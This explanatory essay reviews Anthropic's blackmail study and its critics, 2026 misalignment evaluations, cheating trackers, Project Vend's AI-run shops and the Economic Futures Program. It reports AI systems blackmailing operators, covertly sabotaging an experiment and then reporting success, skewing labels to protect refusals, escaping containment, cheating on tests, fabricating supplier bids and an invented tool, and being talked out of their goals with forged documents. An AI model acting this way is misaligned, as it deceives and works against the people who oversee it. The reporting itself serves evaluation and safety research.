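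A related objection is that the model was completing a story. Language models learn from fiction in which a cornered AI turns on its makers, and the emails read like the opening of such a story. Opus 4 blackmailed less in the "test" runs, where it said the situation was artificial, which counts somewhat against the simplest version of this objection. Hubinger accepted that much of the behaviour probably came from predicting what happens next in a story. He didn't think this excused it, because an operator needs an agent that behaves well even when its emails resemble fiction. That seems right to me as a matter of engineering. Anthropic's later experiments also gave the story explanation a good deal of support.

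The critics have a stronger case about frequency. The chance that a deployed agent blackmails someone is the chance that it meets such a situation multiplied by the chance that it then resorts to blackmail. The study measured only the second number, in a situation designed to make it high. Anthropic knew of no real cases in June 2025. *Good Models, Bad Choices* took this as a sign that alignment training was mostly working. Lynch instead told VentureBeat that permission barriers kept most agents from doing such things. If training prevented the harm, agents should stay safe as companies give them more access, but if the barriers prevented it, the risk rises whenever a company removes one.

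Summerfield and colleagues also objected to the study's language, such as its description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compared a model to an actor, whose role reveals little about the actor's own wishes. The word "blackmail" is defensible because the study scored the messages that models sent, and a threat harms its recipient whatever the intent behind it. Statements that the models "calculated" the best path are much weaker because they depend on the models' written reasoning. The critics' broader complaint about missing control conditions applies only partly to this study, because the researchers removed each pressure in turn.

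### How later Claude models reached zero

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, has scored zero on the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the change, published in May 2026, traced the problem mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools. In the blackmail scenario, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from its original training text. In a related test of sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude.

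The researchers then tried several remedies on Sonnet 4 and measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

- Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the average only from 22% to 15%.
- Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons brought it down to about 3%, and a larger set to about 1%.
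- Conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice did as well as the larger set, with a twenty-eighth of the text.

The last result is the most encouraging because the advice did not resemble the tests. In separate experiments, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the stories did not have to mention blackmail.

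A model may score zero because it behaves better or because it is better at recognizing a famous test. The models in these experiments finished their original training before Anthropic published the study, so that training could not have included accounts of it. This is good evidence that the remedies changed more than the models' recognition of this particular story. Scores are harder to interpret for models with later training data, which could include such accounts.

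Opus 4.5's score of zero is more informative than Sonnet 4.5's near-zero score. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble the test, which Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge can hide a problem without fixing it. Opus 4.5 did not have that training, and it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far less often than Sonnet 4.5. Even so, the researchers wrote that their methods could not rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action.

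### New scenarios in 2026

Testing models in situations they have not seen is a better check. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) built new simulations and deliberately looked for failures, usually with 20 runs per model. In one simulation, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company and had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced the key data with zeros, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted the change only when questioned directly. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. Ten other models, including several versions of Claude, never did so in 200 runs, though many interfered openly.

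Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Opus 4 showed more restraint when it suspected a test. The numbers are small, but Gemini showed no sign of this, so evaluation awareness evidently does not affect every model in the same way.

In another simulation, an agent assisted a company founder who was hiding a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records to hide the evidence in all 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one run, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Altering the records meant obeying a harmful request, which is a different failure from acting against an operator.

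The Claude models did worse as judges of other models. The researchers gave them transcripts in which an AI had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the AI had complied, so the correct answer was always no. They warned the models that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to discourage such refusals in future models. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the researchers instead said that the label "compliant" would discourage refusals, its error rate fell to 16.7%.

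This experiment avoids much of the criticism of the 2025 study. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the change in the warning must have caused the change in the labels. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. Under the original wording, GPT-5.5 made far fewer errors than Mythos Preview (11.1%), but the researchers had picked refusals of a kind that Claude models tend to defend. Still, the result shows that a model can score zero on the blackmail test and quietly work against its instructions elsewhere.

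### Incidents outside the simulations

By 2026, a case resembling the study's scenarios had also occurred without researchers arranging it. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent, known as MJ Rathbun, that proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. This would not count as blackmail under the test's narrow definition, because the agent published its material rather than threatening to, but the agent still put pressure on a person who stood in its way.

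Other incidents began inside AI companies and test environments. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. These cases are evidence of weak containment as well as of how the agents behaved.

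Cheating on assigned tasks is more common and easier to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Asking the models afterwards was little help, since AISI found that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules.

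In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing a wider comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with OpenAI and Anthropic models accounting for the seven lowest. In one example, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. Nobody had threatened to replace that agent or changed its goal, so the tracker measures a different behaviour from the blackmail test, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

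## Project Vend and the Economic Futures Program

On 27 June 2025, a week after the blackmail study, Anthropic reported on whether an agent can do a routine job competently for weeks at a time. An agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month that spring, and the shop lost money. Anthropic launched the Economic Futures Program on the same day as the report.

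### The office shop

Anthropic's partner in the project, Andon Labs, tests AI systems for safety. It had already built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine business, to measure whether models could keep working sensibly over long periods without human help, and early models could not. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon's own account, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 concluded its bank account had been hacked and tried to contact the FBI. The next step was a physical shop.

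Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its system prompt told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, talk to customers on Slack and change prices at the checkout. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also posed as the wholesaler.

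Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also acted on a suggestion to take advance orders for unusual items. Anthropic's staff immediately tried to make it misbehave, but it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

Claudius was much worse at handling money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, metal cubes became popular with customers. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs and sold many of the cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that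 did not exist.

Claudius gave Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Better information could have prevented the losses on the cubes, whereas Claudius resumed the discounts after it had the right information and had made the right decision. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and also blamed weak tools and memory.

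### Claudius claims to be a person

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry parcels, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

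Claudius eventually used the date, 1 April, to explain the episode. It wrote in its notes that security staff had told it at a meeting that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Claudius repeated the explanation to its puzzled colleagues and went back to work, no longer claiming to be a person.

Anthropic could not say what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It acknowledged that the set-up was somewhat deceptive, since Claudius was told to use email but its messages actually went through Slack. More broadly, the company worried that many agents built on similar models might go wrong at once for similar reasons.

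### Were AI middle managers on the horizon?

Despite the losses, Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". It argued that most of Claudius's failures looked fixable, through better scaffolding at first and better models later. It also argued that in some cases an AI manager would only have to match a person's performance at a lower cost.

One month in one shop is weak evidence for this conclusion. Anthropic ran the experiment once, so it could not tell how much of the outcome was luck. No person ran the same shop for comparison, and a human might also have struggled to sell Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that offered it free. The customers were unusual in ways that could have helped or hurt the shop. They tried harder than ordinary shoppers to trick the shopkeeper, but they also bought metal cubes for fun. Claudius also did little middle management,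 since its only supervision was asking Andon's staff to restock the fridge.

The claim that the failures were fixable could be tested, and the first results, in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), were discouraging. By then Andon had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Six language models had run them, selling more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in. The problems were clearly not limited to one model or office.

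In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" and charged $1 for everything, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When someone asked whether this was sustainable, the agent told Andon that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40. It cancelled the orders.

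Another case is relevant to the blackmail study. An agent running on GPT-5 told Andon's staff about a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and supplied technical details when an employee questioned it. When the employee threatened to replace its model or shut it down, the agent offered to stop using the tool but still did not admit to inventing it. The agent did not threaten anyone, but it had no damaging secret to use, so the case is weak evidence about blackmail. However, Andon had also seen no agent on any of its machines refuse maintenance or a shutdown.

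### Phase two

Anthropic published a second *Project Vend* report on 18 December 2025. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5, and had machines in New York and London as well as a second one in San Francisco. It could see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and suppliers, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay for orders itself, so that a person would check each purchase.

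Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on, but the business still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

Anthropic also gave Claudius colleagues, including Seymour Cash, an agent that acted as chief executive. Seymour set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, so the shop lost revenue in other ways. In one message it said the shop was $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target, but by its own sales figure the shortfall was $12,350.80. Some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspected that the shop had begun making money despite its chief executive, which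 ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, stress balls and other merchandise, often at a decent profit. Its work hardly overlapped with Claudius's, which fits the earlier evidence that teams of agents do best on tasks that can be split into separate parts.

One of the most effective changes was a mundane instruction from Anthropic that Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting them to customers. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became realistic.

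The effect of each change is hard to isolate because Anthropic made the changes gradually and did not report testing them separately. Some of the improvement came from outside the software. Staff had tired of pressing for discounts, and Andon bought a laser etching machine that made it easier to profit from engraved cubes. Neither report gives the cost of running the models or the staff time spent stepping in when they failed, and a real business would have to count both.

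Claudius also remained easy to fool. An engineer proposed that the shop agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions it would buy in January, and both Claudius and Seymour were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, staff persuaded Claudius to announce that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business.

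### A trial in a newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's staff were losing interest in tricking Claudius, so in mid-November the company lent a machine to *The Wall Street Journal* for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who stocked it, described the results in an article republished by To Vima.

The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7, as in phase one, and followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. After more than 140 messages, one persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Another invented a company rule that required Claudius to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

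After a week, Anthropic installed the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. It refused discounts for a while. Then a reporter produced forged company documents and board minutes that suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed and accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon suggested that the agent's context window had filled up, making it easier for the model to lose track of its goals. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones customers use. The trial still comes closest to a fair comparison of the two phases, since the same people dealt with both versions. The newer version lasted longer before failing in much the same way, against reporters who had already had a week of practice.

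### Vending-Bench and real shops in 2026

Models have improved steadily in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of the original test, a model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its machine and runs the business for a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or close, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, and the record had been rising by about $822 a month. Andon has estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times the leader's score.

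A higher balance does not always mean better management. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while reaching its score, then a record. Andon Labs considers negotiation essential to a good result, so lying to suppliers may improve a model's score. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive behaviour in several earlier Claude models, an improvement in Opus 4.8 and a regression in Claude Fable 5. Unlike the models in the blackmail study, which acted against their operators, these models pursued the goal they had been given, but in ways that harmed others.

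Andon's real businesses have done much worse than the simulated ones. By the end of 2025, according to technews, Andon considered the best models able to run an office vending machine at a profit. In April 2026 it moved on to a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where rent and wages are much larger costs. Both were still losing money in September.

Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes how Luna, an agent based on Claude, runs the shop, Andon Market, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by mid-September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. The reporter had to order a soda from Luna by telephone, although a human clerk was standing there.

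Luna is a better test of the middle-manager claim than Claudius, because it manages people. It hired two full-time workers, though Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna first had to be reminded of a policy it had written. Pandey (2026) notes in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Felix Carson, one of the clerks, told *IEEE Spectrum* that "it's almost like I'm running the store", but he also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

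Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, manages the café in Stockholm while human baristas make the coffee. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of Mona's early orders, which included 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. The staff began displaying Mona's odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* put sales in the first weeks at more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the spending was on setup. On 12 November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in.

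Those figures are bad for the café but less clearly bad for Anthropic's prediction. Fewer than ten café purchases probably bring in less than a human manager earns in a day, so on many days Mona may cost less than the person it replaces. Anthropic's condition was that an AI match human performance at a lower cost, and the performance is still in doubt. Neither shop can be compared with a similar shop run by a person. A person probably wouldn't have ordered the eggs, but might also have failed to attract customers to the same premises.

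### The Economic Futures Program

Anthropic did not know whether AI managers would replace existing workers or mostly run new kinds of business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already been much gloomier about jobs in general. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise US unemployment from a little over 4% to between 10% and 20%. He gave this as a warning, without a published economic model to support it.

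The Economic Futures Program was meant to provide better evidence. Anthropic divided it into three parts:

- Research grants of up to $50,000, along with free use of Claude and partnerships with research institutions.
- Events at which researchers and officials could develop and assess policy proposals.
- An expansion of the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use Claude for work, to follow changes over time.

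The grants were for empirical studies, and Anthropic asked recipients to present their findings within six months. Each award came with $5,000 of credit for using Claude and advice on analysing the Index. Georgetown University agreed to host a symposium in Washington in September 2025, and the London School of Economics agreed to host one in London that November. Applicants submitted proposals of two or three pages for policies that a government or organisation could adopt within 18 months.

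Six months is enough time to study existing data on hiring or productivity, but not to test a forecast that runs to 2030, especially if companies reduce hiring first and cut existing jobs later. The Index is better suited to testing such a forecast because it follows usage for years, but it records only what people do with Claude, so it cannot show whether anyone lost a job as a result.

In September 2025 Anthropic reported in its Index that about 77% of business use through its programming interface involved handing tasks over to Claude, compared with about half of use in the Claude app. The following month it published policy ideas from economists and other researchers, grouped by how severely AI might disrupt work. They included grants for training workers, taxes on computing and, for the most extreme cases, national funds that would own stakes in AI.

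Anthropic expanded the effort in June 2026 with a $200 million research fund, a $150 million fellowship and a policy framework tied to levels of unemployment. Tying policy to unemployment lets people who disagree about Amodei's forecast still agree on what to do if it comes true. The weakness is that the overall rate can stay low while young people looking for a first office job, the group he was most worried about, struggle to find one.

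### Paying for research on its own effects

Anthropic has a financial interest in the results of this research, but it is not obvious which way any bias would run. Evidence of higher productivity would help sell Claude. Evidence of large job losses could lead to new taxes or regulation, though even alarming forecasts can serve as advertising because they imply that Claude is very capable.

The 2025 programme had some protections. Universities hosted the symposia, and Anthropic promised to release its Index data regularly so that other economists could check analyses based on them. Anthropic also asked recipients to share their findings, which makes it harder for an unwelcome result to go unreported. But in the published terms, Anthropic does not explain who chooses the recipients, whether it can see a paper before publication, or whether an outside panel has any say. It describes the research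 as independent but does not guarantee researchers the right to publish whatever their results show.

Bias can also enter through the choice of questions. Anthropic's list is fairly broad and covers job displacement, taxation and income support. It also includes a question about which policies would remove barriers to AI adoption by small businesses, but none about when slower adoption might be better. Researchers could propose other topics, but they would still depend on Anthropic for data on how people use Claude, and they cannot inspect the private conversations behind those data.

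These gaps mattered less when the largest grant was $50,000, which an economist could decline and still study the subject. A $200 million fund could pay for 4,000 grants of that size. At that scale, the people who choose the projects can influence which questions a whole field studies, even if they never interfere with a result. An outside selection panel and a written right to publish would address much of the objection and place little burden on Anthropic.
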